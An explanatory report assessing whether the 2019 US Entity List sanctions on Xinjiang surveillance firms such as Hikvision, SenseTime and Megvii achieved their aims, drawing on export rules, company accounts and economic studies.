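# The effectiveness of the 2019 US sanctions on Xinjiang surveillance companies

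## What the 2019 listing restricted and how its success can be judged

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with items covered by US export rules without a licence. The department first published it in February 1997 to keep American goods out of foreign weapons programmes, and has since widened the grounds for adding a name. On 7 October 2019 it announced that it was adding 28 Chinese organisations over the repression of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China. This 2019 listing took effect on 9 October.

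The Chinese government had detained more than a million people from these minorities since 2017, according to Amy Lehr and Maria Bechrakis in *The United States Blacklisted 28 Chinese Entities over Repression of Muslim Minorities*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. They describe a police system that watches people through facial recognition and phone monitoring, and uses software to pick out "high risk" individuals for the camps. They add that the US government had never before explicitly given human rights as the reason for an entry on the list.

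### The 28 bodies and the case against them

Twenty of the 28 listed entities are government bodies: the Xinjiang region's public security bureau (the police authority), 18 local bureaus under it, and Xinjiang Police College. The other eight are companies. Hikvision is the world's largest supplier of video surveillance equipment, and Dahua also sells surveillance cameras. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu sell facial recognition software. iFlytek sells speech recognition and translation products, and Meiya Pico sells forensic tools for extracting data from phones. Yixin's business is less clear. Lehr and Bechrakis describe it as a supplier of micro- and nanofabrication equipment that reportedly analyses data for the authorities, an odd combination, and one of its aliases, Ecguard, sounds more like the name of a security firm.

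A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides by majority vote who goes on the list. It needs only reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that an organization has taken part in activities contrary to US foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. In *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the rule published by Commerce's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the committee found that the police bodies were "engaging in" such activities and that the companies were "enabling" them. The rule contains no separate findings about what each company did. The committee also did not have to show that American technology had played any part in the abuses, according to the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025).

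### What a supplier had to do

An American hard-drive maker with an order from Hikvision in November 2019, for example, first had to check whether the drives were "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. Anything leaving the United States is, and so are American-made goods already abroad, so a distributor in Singapore or Shenzhen had to make the same check. The seller then had to check whether a listed entity was a party to the deal, as purchaser, consignee or end user. Selling through an unlisted middleman made no legal difference if Hikvision was the end user.

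If the answer to both was yes, the supplier needed a licence, whatever the item. Many ordinary commercial goods can go to China without a licence, but after 9 October 2019 even printer paper for Hikvision needed one. The bureau also withdrew all licence exceptions, which let exporters ship without applying. Only shipments already aboard a carrier on 9 October could go ahead under the old rules.

Officials would consider applications case by case for a small group of items, mainly equipment for detecting explosives, radiation and chemical or biological agents, some related software, and certain medical and consumer goods that protect against such agents. Hogan Lovells' *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, lists latex gloves, disinfectant soap and surgical masks among its examples of these goods. Applications for everything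 else, including hard drives and processors, faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would refuse them unless the applicant showed good reason to approve.

A presumption still leaves officials some discretion. CSIS's *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*, by William Carter and William Crumpler, cited the example of the telecoms company Huawei. Commerce put Huawei on the list in May 2019, then issued a general licence that let much of its American business continue. Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Organizations to the Entity List* (2019) considered a similar reprieve unlikely for the newly listed bodies because they had a much smaller presence in the United States.

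The listing left a wider gap for subsidiaries. It covered a company's branch offices but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, so suppliers could sell to a subsidiary that was not acting as a front for its parent. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap with a rule that would automatically apply the same restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed bodies. The bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), which sets out the rule, soon suspended it, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

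### The de minimis rule

Under the de minimis rule, foreign-made goods are exempt from US export controls if their controlled American content is worth no more than a set share of their price. For most goods going to China, the share is 25%, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content*. Some military items, encryption technology and high-performance computers have stricter limits.

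"Controlled" does a lot of work here. Suppose a factory in Taiwan builds a video recorder and sells it to Dahua for $1,000. Inside are an American chip worth $200, of a type that needs a licence for China, and American hard drives worth $300, of a type that does not. Only the chip counts:

200 ÷ 1,000 × 100 = 20%

That share is below 25%, so the factory needs no licence, although half the recorder's value is American. If the chip cost $300, the share would be 30%, and the factory would have to apply for a licence and expect a refusal.

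The hard drives do not count as controlled content, even though the buyer is on the Entity List. Under the guidelines in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734*, exporters determine which parts are controlled from the restrictions on the destination country and ignore the Entity List. That is the 2025 text, but the bureau's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, a summary of the rules as they stood from October 2015, also put no limit on lightly controlled parts in goods bound for China. An American firm therefore needs a licence to sell a drive to Dahua, but the same drive needs none when it arrives inside a Taiwanese recorder. American technology used to design or produce a foreign-made product does not count as content either, so a chip made in Taiwan to an American design may contain no controlled content.

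### Buying from the companies and investing in them

The listing restricts only goods, software and technology going to the listed companies. American shops could still buy Hikvision cameras, and American pension funds could still hold Hikvision shares. The bureau has no authority over imports, and it states in its FAQs that a listing "does not create a prohibition on purchases". It advises buyers to be careful only with American goods that a listed organisation may have obtained without a licence. A listing by itself also does not stop a bank from sending money to a listed company, unless the bank knows that it is financing an illegal export.

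The US government had harsher tools, such as the Treasury's separate list of "Specially Designated Nationals". The Treasury freezes the assets of those on the list and bars Americans from dealing with them. The Morrison Foerster lawyers noted that the administration had not used this list against bodies on the Entity List, and said that doing so would be a major escalation.

### Four possible aims and the evidence for each

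Whether the 2019 listing worked depends on what it was for, and people have read at least four purposes into it.

The Commerce Department had the narrow stated aim of keeping American technology out of the abuses. In the announcement by the U.S. Department of Commerce (2019), Secretary Wilbur Ross promised that the action would "ensure that our technologies" are "not used to repress defenseless minority populations". The rule was worded more modestly, stating that reviewing shipments in advance would "enhance" the bureau's ability to prevent such use. In either case, success depends on where American goods end up. Good evidence would be purchase records or dismantled equipment showing that police systems installed in Xinjiang after October 2019 contained no newly supplied American parts. Refused licences would be weaker evidence, because parts can travel through distributors or inside foreign-made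 goods. A drop in American sales to Hikvision would also be ambiguous, since Hikvision sells far beyond Xinjiang. Even complete success might not help anyone there, because the police could continue the abuses with the same cameras containing Chinese chips.

Commerce did not claim that the listing was meant to weaken the companies, but much of the early comment judged it by whether it would. Surfaro, in *Impact Expected From Commerce Department's Rules on Largest Chinese Video Surveillance*, an opinion piece for a security industry association, forecast a "moderate to high" impact on the industry. Showing that the listing weakened a company requires comparing its sales, products or access to money with what they would have been had Commerce not listed it. A company can grow every year and still be smaller than it would have been without the listing. Carter and Crumpler expected hardware makers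 such as Hikvision, which needed specialised American components, to suffer more than software developers such as Yitu or Megvii. If the software developers suffered more, lost components would be a poor explanation for the damage.

A third possible aim is to change what the companies do. The evidence would be police contracts in Xinjiang that a company ended or declined, or products it withdrew, with some sign that the listing was the reason. Lehr and Bechrakis cite reporting that Hikvision and Dahua built a system for recognising ethnic minorities but began to phase it out in 2018, a year before the listing, so the listing cannot have been the reason. The listing also gave companies little to work towards. They may ask the committee to remove them, but removal takes a unanimous vote, while addition took only a majority, and the rule does not set out what a company would have to do to be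 removed.

The remaining aim is to express disapproval. Ross's statement that the US government "cannot and will not tolerate the brutal suppression of ethnic minorities" fits this aim as well as the first. If the aim was only to state disapproval publicly, the listing succeeded the day it was announced. A harder test is whether it led customers, universities, investors or other governments to break off dealings that were still legal. Surfaro quotes Isaac Stone Fish of the Asia Society, who expected people to "think twice" about working with the companies, and expected the harm to their reputations to exceed the financial harm. In an early sign of this, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began reviewing its partnership with SenseTime after the listing, according to TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology. But TechNode also reported that MIT was reviewing its ties to iFlytek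 in June 2019, and that Rutgers University had already cut its own, so universities had begun to pull back before the listing.

Commerce's words therefore support the first and fourth aims. Hikvision's continued profits are a poor reason to call the listing a failure by its own standard. Reduced access to American chips is also a poor reason to call it a success for people in Xinjiang.

### The Chinese view of the real target

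Chinese officials rejected the stated purpose. Geng Shuang, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the accusations "made-up pretexts" for interference, and the state news agency Xinhua said the move was aimed at "hindering China's development". On this view, the US was targeting China's AI industry.

There is something to be said for it. The Chinese government had named some of the companies as national champions in AI. The announcement came days before Vice-Premier Liu He was due in Washington for trade talks, although Commerce denied any connection. The licence requirement also covers every American item for every use, so it applies to a chip for a hotel camera in Brazil as much as to one for a police station in Kashgar, which is more than the stated purpose strictly needs. (A defender could reply that nobody in Washington can follow a chip once Hikvision has it.)

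Carter and Crumpler concluded that the listing was "about Xinjiang first and foremost", while granting that it suited the administration's wider aims in AI. The choice of names supports their conclusion. Twenty of the 28 listed entities are police bodies with no AI business, and reporters had linked the best-known companies to surveillance. If the government had only wanted to slow Chinese AI, it would have had little reason to leave out Baidu or Tencent. Mixed motives seem most likely. The motive has limited bearing on how to judge the results, because harm to the companies is an effect of the listing whether or not the government intended it.

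### Other US measures on the same companies

The 2019 listing is one of several US measures that affect these companies. The most recent come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve electronic equipment before anyone may import or sell it in the United States. In June 2026, the FCC expanded a 2022 ban on new models, according to AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026). It set out the wider ban in a public notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026). Owners may keep using equipment they have already bought, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Ban Expanded by FCC*. A rule on components followed in October. Smalley's *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (2026) reports that the FCC first used this rule against two devices with chips from Huawei's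 subsidiary HiSilicon.

| Date | Measure | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Federal procurement ban | Federal agencies may not buy surveillance equipment from Hikvision or Dahua |
| May and August 2020 | Chip rules on Huawei | Foreign chipmakers need a licence to supply Huawei, including HiSilicon, with chips made using certain US technology |
| June 2021 | Treasury investment ban | Americans may not buy securities of named companies: Hikvision at first, then SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and Meiya Pico from December 2021 |
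| November 2022 | FCC ban on new models | The FCC no longer approves new models of covered equipment from Hikvision and Dahua |
| March 2023 | Listing of Hikvision subsidiaries | Suppliers need a licence to send US items to five more Hikvision firms in Xinjiang |
| June 2026 | FCC ban on older models | From 16 July nobody may import or market covered equipment that the FCC approved before its 2022 rules |
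| October 2026 | FCC rule on components | Devices may not enter the US market with smart components from makers on the FCC's list |

The effects of the 2019 listing are hard to separate from those of other events. The procurement ban took effect eight weeks earlier, so a comparison of Hikvision's American sales before and after October 2019 would reflect both measures. Hikvision executives told reporters in 2019 that the company relied little on American technology and used chips from suppliers including HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary. A chip shortage at Hikvision in late 2020 could therefore be due to the US rules on Huawei. The pandemic, which began within three months of the listing, also distorted figures across the industry.

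A common way to separate such effects is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in listed firms with the change in similar unlisted firms. For example, if yearly growth fell from 20% to 10% at the listed companies and from 20% to 16% at their unlisted rivals, the estimated effect would be a loss of six percentage points. These numbers are invented. The method assumes that nothing else affected the listed firms alone, but the table lists things that did. The listing may also have affected the rivals. Some may have picked up customers that the listed companies lost, which would exaggerate the effect, and others may have stockpiled parts for fear of being listed next. Even the starting point is doubtful, since Hikvision had begun looking for alternative suppliers in late 2018.

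The effects of these measures can still be partly separated because each restricts something different. The 2019 listing restricts supplies to the companies, so if an American shop stops stocking Hikvision cameras after 2022, the FCC ban is the more likely cause. The procurement ban and the FCC's bans on new and older models do not name iFlytek, so the effect of losing American supplies is easier to isolate for iFlytek than for Hikvision. However, iFlytek makes speech software, so its experience may be a poor guide to that of a camera maker.

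## Sales at home and abroad after the listing

Hikvision's revenue was 60% higher in 2025 than in 2019, the year of the listing. Two-thirds of the increase came in the first two years, and the company grew slowly from 2022 to 2025. The table's figures come from Hikvision's *2021 Annual Report* (2022), *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and *2025 Annual Report* (2026). "Main business" means security equipment and excludes newer lines such as robots and car electronics.

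| Year | Revenue (RMB bn) | Growth | Net profit (RMB bn) | Sales to Chinese public bodies (RMB bn) | Overseas main business, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 57.7 | 15.7% | 12.4 | 15.3 | 26.5% |
| 2020 | 63.5 | 10.1% | 13.4 | 16.0 | 25.9% |
| 2021 | 81.4 | 28.2% | 16.8 | 19.2 | 23.2% |
| 2022 | 83.2 | 2.1% | 12.8 | 16.1 | 26.5% |
| 2023 | 89.3 | 7.4% | 14.1 | 15.4 | 26.8% |
| 2024 | 92.5 | 3.5% | 12.0 | 13.5 | 28.1% |
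| 2025 | 92.5 | 0.0% | 14.2 | 12.9 | 29.4% |

Hikvision then returned to growth. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue rose 12.6% to RMB 74.04 billion and its net profit rose 39% to RMB 12.91 billion, according to its third-quarter report, *2026年三季度报告* (2026).

Hikvision's revenue growth was already slowing before the listing. Revenue grew 31% in 2017, 19% in 2018 and 16% in 2019, so anyone who simply compared growth before and after the listing would blame it for a slowdown that began earlier. Growth then rose to an average of 18.8% a year over 2020 and 2021, which does not fit well with the listing having caused the slowdown. The pandemic distorted both years, but averaging them evens out some of the dip and the rebound.

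Sales did not slow significantly until 2022, more than two years after the listing. Stockpiled parts could have delayed the effect of a restriction on supplies, but that would not easily explain the recovery in 2026, when the listing was still in force.

The other listed companies had mixed results. Between 2019 and 2024 Dahua's annual revenue rose from about RMB 26 billion to RMB 32 billion, and iFlytek's more than doubled, from about RMB 10 billion to RMB 23 billion. SenseTime's revenue rose from RMB 3.0 billion in 2019 to RMB 4.7 billion in 2021, fell to RMB 3.4 billion by 2023 and then partly recovered. Carter and Crumpler had expected the hardware makers to suffer more than the software developers, but on revenue alone SenseTime, a software developer, did not fit that prediction. However, its decline followed the Treasury investment ban of December 2021 more closely than the 2019 listing.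 iFlytek is better evidence of the listing's effect because it was subject to neither that ban nor the FCC's, and its revenue grew fastest of the four.

### Weak demand from public bodies in China

Hikvision's sales to Chinese public bodies fell by a third between 2021 and 2025. In its 2024 report, the company warned investors about "continuous adjustments in fiscal spending and real estate investment" in China. The property slump also cut the income of Chinese local governments, which had long relied on selling land to developers.

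The listing could have cost the company sales at home by making its products worse or scarcer, but customers elsewhere did not behave as if that had happened. Overseas sales in the main business rose 44% between 2021 and 2025, although many of those buyers could have chosen a foreign rival. The number of units that Hikvision sold across all its businesses rose from 139 million in 2020 to 245 million in 2024, so a general shortage of parts is an unlikely explanation. (The servers that analyse video for a police force need more advanced chips than an ordinary camera does, so lost components may have hurt public-sector sales more than others.)

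About 60% of Hikvision's revenue growth between 2019 and 2025 came from newer lines outside security equipment, such as robots, smart-home devices, car electronics and thermal imaging. Revenue from these lines rose from RMB 4.4 billion to RMB 25.5 billion. Hikvision runs them through subsidiaries such as HikRobot and EZVIZ, which the 2019 listing did not cover, so the listing may have restricted the fastest-growing part of the group least. The main business's sales in China rose by only about 5% over the same period.

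### Customers and governments abroad

Hikvision's results announcement (2026) put the overseas share of its 2025 revenue at 29.42%, but that figure covers only the main business. With the newer business lines included, the overseas share rose from 27.0% in 2021 to 34.5% in 2024 and 37.1% in 2025. Weak sales in China account for part of the rise, but total overseas sales also grew, from RMB 22.0 billion in 2021 to RMB 34.3 billion in 2025.

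Hikvision reports "sustained, robust growth" in emerging markets. A note by the Chinese broker China Galaxy Securities, *经营质量显著改善，AI 大模型规模化落地* (2026), also describes rapid growth in developing countries, and fast-growing sales of door-entry systems, alarms and commercial displays. Growth in developing countries can hide losses in richer ones. Hikvision told shareholders in 2025 that it faced "standing, severe repression in some foreign countries".

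Several governments and institutions had by then restricted its cameras, mostly on security grounds:

- In April 2021 the European Parliament called for the removal of Hikvision's thermal cameras from its own buildings, citing the risk that the company was contributing to abuses in Xinjiang.
- In November 2022 the British government told departments to stop installing cameras from companies subject to China's National Intelligence Law at sensitive sites.
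- In February 2023 Australia said it would remove Hikvision and Dahua cameras from government buildings, because of the risk of spying.
- In June 2025 Canada ordered Hikvision's Canadian subsidiary to close, on grounds of national security.

The European Parliament's vote is the best evidence here that the 2019 listing persuaded others to shun the companies over Xinjiang, if that was its aim, though the vote came 18 months later. The other three governments gave a reason that would also have applied to a Chinese camera maker with no business in Xinjiang.

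Dahua sold its US subsidiary in early 2024, after the FCC had stopped approving its new models. Hikvision's total revenue rose 13.7% in the third quarter of 2026, when the FCC's ban on older models took effect. Growth elsewhere evidently outweighed the loss of what remained of its American market.

### The MITRE study of 149 listed firms

The broadest attempt to estimate how listed firms would have done without a listing is *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), by economists at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They studied additions to the Entity List in general, starting with 1,227 Chinese entries. They found financial data for 660 of these in Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts, and kept the 149 with enough years of data between 2012 and 2024.

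The main method is a form of difference-in-differences designed for firms listed in different years. It measures each group's changes from the year before its listing, gives more weight to the unlisted firms that most resembled the listed ones beforehand, and averages the results across all listing years.

Over the five years after listing, listed firms' revenue was on average 58% lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33% lower and total assets 36% lower. Cash fell by 51% and intangible assets, such as patents and licences, by 61%. The revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, though only firms listed before 2020 had been listed long enough to be included in the fifth-year figure.

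Albertson and colleagues found no significant effect on profit, on the solvency ratio (roughly the share of a firm's assets funded by its owners rather than by debt) or on the current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts). They conclude that listed firms shrink but do not generally fail. They acknowledge that this result is partly due to the sample, which includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after their listing and so would leave out a firm that collapsed within a year.

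The economists suggest three explanations for why restricting what a firm can buy would reduce what it sells: its products get worse without American parts, customers see the listing as a warning and go elsewhere, or the firm cannot make enough to fill its orders. They cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

Albertson and colleagues also compared industries, using a second method that repeatedly paired each listed firm with a randomly chosen similar firm in the same industry. Revenue fell in every group, and faster in electronics and computers than in other industries. Computer firms cut staff within a year, while electronics firms kept more workers relative to their sales and their costs rose. Assets and debts fell mainly at firms outside these two industries. The researchers suggest that state support may have protected some of the most exposed firms.

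### Could Hikvision have lost 58% of its revenue?

Suppose the average applied to Hikvision in 2025. Its actual revenue of RMB 92.51 billion would then be the 42% that remained after the loss:

92.51 ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ RMB 220 billion

Hikvision's revenue would have had to grow by 25% a year for six years to rise from RMB 57.7 billion in 2019 to about RMB 220 billion. It grew by 16% in 2019, and growth was slowing.

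The 58% may itself overstate the estimate. The economists measured revenue in logarithms, and a difference in logarithms is not quite a percentage. If the 58% is really a difference of 0.58 in logarithms, the loss is

1 − e^(−0.58) ≈ 44%

and Hikvision's revenue without the listing would have been about RMB 165 billion. That still requires growth of 19% a year.

A more cautious benchmark assumes that Hikvision kept growing at its 2019 rate of 15.7%, which would have brought its revenue to about RMB 138 billion in 2025. Actual revenue was 33% lower. That gap also includes the effects of the fall in Chinese public spending, the pandemic, every later US measure and the normal slowing of growth at a company that was already very large. The listing itself therefore probably reduced revenue by well under a third. Its effect could even have been close to zero, since revenue in 2021 was above the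 level this benchmark projects.

Hikvision is almost certainly not in the MITRE sample. The paper doesn't name the firms, but their revenue before listing averaged only RMB 700 million, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they varied) of RMB 534 million. Including Hikvision, which had revenue of about RMB 50 billion in 2018, would have pushed the standard deviation above RMB 1.7 billion, unless the economists capped extreme values. The firms also had an average of 637 employees, whereas Hikvision had more than 25,000 in research and development alone in 2021. Dahua and iFlytek are unlikely to be in the sample for the same reasons. Smaller companies from the 2019 listing, such as Meiya Pico, could be among the 149 firms in the sample.

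The sample also differs in why its firms were listed. According to the economists, the government usually cites China's military modernisation, not human rights. Some firms were probably also under other US restrictions, whose effects the estimate would include. The study is good evidence that the Entity List can badly hurt a medium-sized Chinese firm, but a poor guide to how it affected the world's largest camera maker.

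In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) studied a more comparable group, manufacturing and information technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges, where Hikvision's shares trade. They matched companies that were added to the Entity List between 2018 and 2022 with similar companies that were not. They found no significant effect on total income in the year a company was added or the year after. The study could have missed a small effect or one that appeared later, but it should have detected a first-year loss of 35% like the one in the MITRE study.

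### Patents and research spending

A company can keep its sales and still fall behind technically. *Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, compared the patent applications of firms added to the Entity List between 2013 and 2019 with those of firms in the same sectors with similar patent records. Listed firms filed 9.9% fewer applications than they otherwise would have. When applications were adjusted for quality, based on how often later patents cited them, the reduction was 14.0%.

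The whole decline in patent filings came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. These firms worked with Americans less after listing, while firms without such ties filed no fewer patents, and on some measures more. The decline was also smaller at firms with the largest stocks of good patents in their industries. This suggests that losing collaborators hurt the listed firms more than losing access to chips, which would leave a firm with a strong research staff, such as Hikvision, relatively well protected.

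Hayakawa and Yang review three studies from 2024 that found that listed firms do more research. Anwar et al. and Shen et al. found increases in patents or in research spending relative to assets. Hu et al. found higher research spending but little or no change in the number of patents.

Part of the disagreement may arise because the ratio of research spending to assets rises when assets fall. Hayakawa and Yang found that research spending did not change significantly after listing, while total assets fell by about 6%. If a firm keeps spending RMB 10 million on research while its assets fall from RMB 100 million to RMB 94 million, the ratio rises from 10% to 10.6%. Their evidence for this explanation is not conclusive, because the fall in assets was no longer significant when they used another method, and the ratio did not rise significantly in their sample.

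The studies also measure different things: research spending and patents, which reflect only some of the results of that spending, often years later. Both findings can be true, because a firm that loses its American partners may have to spend more to get fewer inventions. Government money may widen the gap between spending and patents. Hayakawa and Yang found that subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23%, with the clearest increase among firms facing a presumption of denial, as the 2019 companies did for most goods.

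Hikvision's spending on research and development rose from RMB 6.4 billion in 2020 to RMB 11.75 billion in 2025. As a share of revenue, it rose from 9.5% in 2019 to 12.7% in 2025, but it had also risen in the two years before the listing, from 7.6% in 2017. Hikvision describes the spending since 2018 as a response to a "continuously deteriorating global operating environment", which covers far more than the Entity List. The extra spending may have helped the company replace American technology, but it also added to its costs. Between 2021 and 2025, annual research spending rose by RMB 3.5 billion while annual net profit fell by RMB 2.6 billion.

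## Access to American components and to stock markets

American officials were reportedly considering a ban on supplies to Hikvision by May 2019, five months before they imposed one, and the company used the time to stockpile. Dai reported that summer in *Chinese surveillance giant Hikvision stockpiles crucial parts* that its stocks of components had risen by more than 90% in six months and its stocks of finished goods by 30%. Huang Fanghong, Hikvision's board secretary, told investors that other suppliers could step in but that "it takes time to switch from one to another". A stockpile keeps production going while engineers redesign a camera around a different chip and the new supplier gets up to speed.

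SenseTime had also prepared. In *Banned, But Not Broken*, a Wire China article on the company, Hawkins (2020) quoted a statement from Xu Bing, a board member, who claimed "a sufficient level of hardware reserve", but SenseTime would not tell her how long the reserve would last. *Chinese surveillance companies on U.S. blacklist still using Silicon Valley components*, a Marketplace radio report from December 2019, quoted analysts who saw no short-term shortage at any of the eight companies.

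### Replacing American parts, and continuing to buy them

On the day the listing took effect, Hikvision's chief executive, Hu Yangzhong, told analysts that most of the company's chips came from Chinese suppliers, but admitted that it still relied heavily on the United States for some advanced parts. These included lenses and photoelectric devices, which convert light into electrical signals. He would not give the American share of its supplies, according to TechNode. Hikvision promised to spend more on research and on designing its own chips. Other companies on the list found replacements elsewhere in Asia and in Europe, an analyst told Marketplace.

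Some American firms legally kept selling to the sanctioned companies. Ambarella, a Californian chip designer that supplied Hikvision and Dahua, told its investors in November 2019 that it could still ship some foreign-made chips to both companies. It did not expect the listing to have "a significant impact". Under the de minimis rule, a chip made abroad does not need a licence if it contains little enough controlled American content. Doug Fuller, a specialist on Chinese technology at City University of Hong Kong, described this to Hawkins as a "very large loophole".

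Some American components probably also reached the companies illegally. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Eurasia Group consultancy, believed that some of the companies were buying American chips from unofficial resellers abroad. This is an informed opinion, not a record of sales, and nobody has published a good estimate of the quantities.

The best-documented case of an American chip in a listed company's product after 2019 appears in a police contract from December 2022, more than three years after the listing. IPVM, an American research firm that covers the surveillance industry, obtained the contract. The government of Chengmai County, on the southern island of Hainan, had specified a Hikvision facial recognition product that ran on Nvidia hardware, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips*. Nvidia replied that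 it had no control over "downstream sale of its products".

The contract, worth $6 million, went to another firm that was to use Hikvision's products. It does not show when Hikvision got the Nvidia hardware or whether anyone broke the law in supplying it. The chips could have come from the 2019 stockpile, from a reseller or through a legal exemption. Hainan is also far from Xinjiang. Even so, the listing had failed in at least one case to meet Commerce's stated aim of stopping American technology from being used to repress minorities, because this product could pick out Uyghur faces as a standard feature.

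### HiSilicon's collapse

Hikvision's confidence in October 2019 rested largely on HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary. HiSilicon's share of the world market for surveillance-camera chips fell from an estimated 60% in 2018 to less than 4% by 2021, according to SiliconANGLE's *Huawei subsidiary ships advanced surveillance camera chips* (2023). It fell because US rules on Huawei had, by August 2020, cut HiSilicon off from the foreign factories that made its chips. The largest known shock to Hikvision's chip supply therefore came from rules aimed at Huawei rather than at Hikvision.

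The Huawei rules and the 2019 listing may also have worsened each other's effects on Hikvision. The company could have replaced its HiSilicon chips with any American chip on the market if it had not been listed, but the listing limited it to Chinese, Taiwanese and other foreign chips and the American designs that fell outside the rules. Some of the damage in 2020 and 2021 may therefore have come from the two measures combined, and comparing dates cannot divide that damage between them.

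The shock was temporary. Other chip designers, including Taiwan's Novatek, picked up HiSilicon's customers, and Hikvision sold 76% more units in 2024 than in 2020. In 2023, HiSilicon began shipping new surveillance chips to camera makers in China and abroad.

### How listed firms changed their suppliers

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, looked for the same pattern across many Chinese firms. They used FactSet Revere, a commercial database of supplier relationships and their start and end dates. They compared Chinese firms on US export control lists with Chinese firms that were not listed, from three years before the listing to three years after. Their sample includes firms on the Entity List and on two other Commerce lists, one of which is much milder.

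The results come as coefficients that need converting into percentages. For example, the coefficient for American suppliers lost is 0.567 in one version of the analysis:

e^0.567 − 1 ≈ 76%

Targeted firms ended 76% more relationships with American suppliers than they otherwise would have. The table converts the other results in the same way and gives a range where the two versions differ.

| Outcome for targeted Chinese firms | Estimated change |
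|---|---|
| Relationships with US suppliers ended | 70–76% more |
| New relationships with US suppliers | 19–23% fewer (not statistically significant) |
| New relationships with Chinese suppliers | 49–60% more |
| Total number of suppliers | No significant change |
| Chinese share of suppliers | 34–35% higher |
| US share of suppliers | 25–28% lower |

The changes in shares are relative. If 40% of a firm's suppliers were Chinese, an increase of 35% would take the figure to 54%.

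Crosignani and colleagues conclude that targeted firms quickly replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones. They find that suppliers in allied countries such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had 14–17% more revenue after the US targeted one of their Chinese customers, which suggests that some of the business American suppliers lost went to them. When they included suppliers from all regions outside the US, the increase was much smaller and only weakly significant.

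The method counts suppliers, not what they supply. A firm that loses Nvidia and finds a Chinese chip designer has the same number of suppliers as before, even if the new chip is half as fast. FactSet collects its data from company filings, press releases and news reports. A listed firm and its American supplier both have good reason to stop mentioning each other, so some of the relationships that disappeared from the data may have continued through a distributor. The results for Chinese firms are based on only 211 yearly observations of targeted firms.

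American suppliers with a targeted customer also dropped other Chinese customers, ending 50–75% more of those relationships than similar exporters did. They took on fewer new Chinese customers too. The paper reports a fall of 60–68%, but its coefficients of −0.472 and −0.523 imply 38–41%, and the economists seem to have left out the minus sign when converting them to percentages. Either way, American suppliers became warier of unlisted Chinese firms, so the listed companies' unlisted rivals may have lost American suppliers as well. Comparing the two groups would then make the effect of a listing look too small.

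American suppliers' share prices also fell by an average of 2.5% relative to the market after the controls targeted one of their customers, a combined loss of about $130 billion in market value. That figure covers 250 events between 2010 and 2022, so only a small part of it can be due to the 2019 listing.

### Software companies and chips for training AI

The software developers also coped with the listing at first. A year later, Feng and Xue reported in *China's AI unicorns overcame US tech ban but face bigger challenge* that SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu had suffered less disruption to their supplies than people had feared. By then the companies were more worried about relying on government surveillance orders in a market that had become crowded.

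SenseTime's and iFlytek's needs have changed since 2019. Training a large AI model takes thousands of advanced processors, and far fewer firms can make those than can make a decent camera chip. The supply of processors therefore probably limits the two companies more today than the supply of any component did in 2019. The 2019 listing is not the main reason, because separate US rules have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to every company in China, listed or not, since October 2022. The listing has an additional effect only when it stops SenseTime and iFlytek from buying a chip that those rules would let an unlisted competitor such as Baidu buy. A shortage of training chips at either company is thus weak evidence that the listing worked.

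### Megvii's two attempts to sell shares

The Entity List did not bar anyone from investing in the eight companies, but it could still deter investors and stock exchanges. Hikvision, Dahua, iFlytek and Meiya Pico already had shares on the Shenzhen exchange in 2019. The effect is best judged by what happened to Megvii, Yitu and SenseTime, which were all losing money and wanted to go public.

Megvii applied to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 25 August 2019, six weeks before the US added it to the Entity List. The exchange then reportedly asked for more information about the listing, and Megvii postponed its share sale in December. Activists and local investors had also petitioned the exchange to reject the application. According to *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment* (Lau, 2021), Megvii answered with a 600-page document that described its ties to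 Xinjiang as "minimal".

GlobalCapital's *US blacklisted-Megvii wins approval for Hong Kong IPO* reports that the Hong Kong exchange approved the listing, citing two people close to the deal. The application lapsed in late February 2020 because Megvii had not completed the share sale within the six months Hong Kong allows. Udemans, writing for TechNode, listed the protests in Hong Kong, the trade war and the new coronavirus among the reasons for the delays. Megvii planned to reapply with updated accounts but never did, according to Song's *After aborted Hong Kong IPO, AI unicorn Megvii shifts to Shanghai's Star*.

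The 2019 listing probably did matter here, through the delay. Without the extra questions, Megvii might have sold its shares in late 2019, before the pandemic. The Treasury investment ban cannot have played any part, since it did not reach Megvii until December 2021. Megvii's losses may have: it lost RMB 5.2 billion in the first half of 2019 on revenue of RMB 949 million. (That looks worse than it was. Some of Megvii's losses came from an accounting rule under which a private company records a loss when its investors' preferred shares rise in value, although it pays out no cash.)

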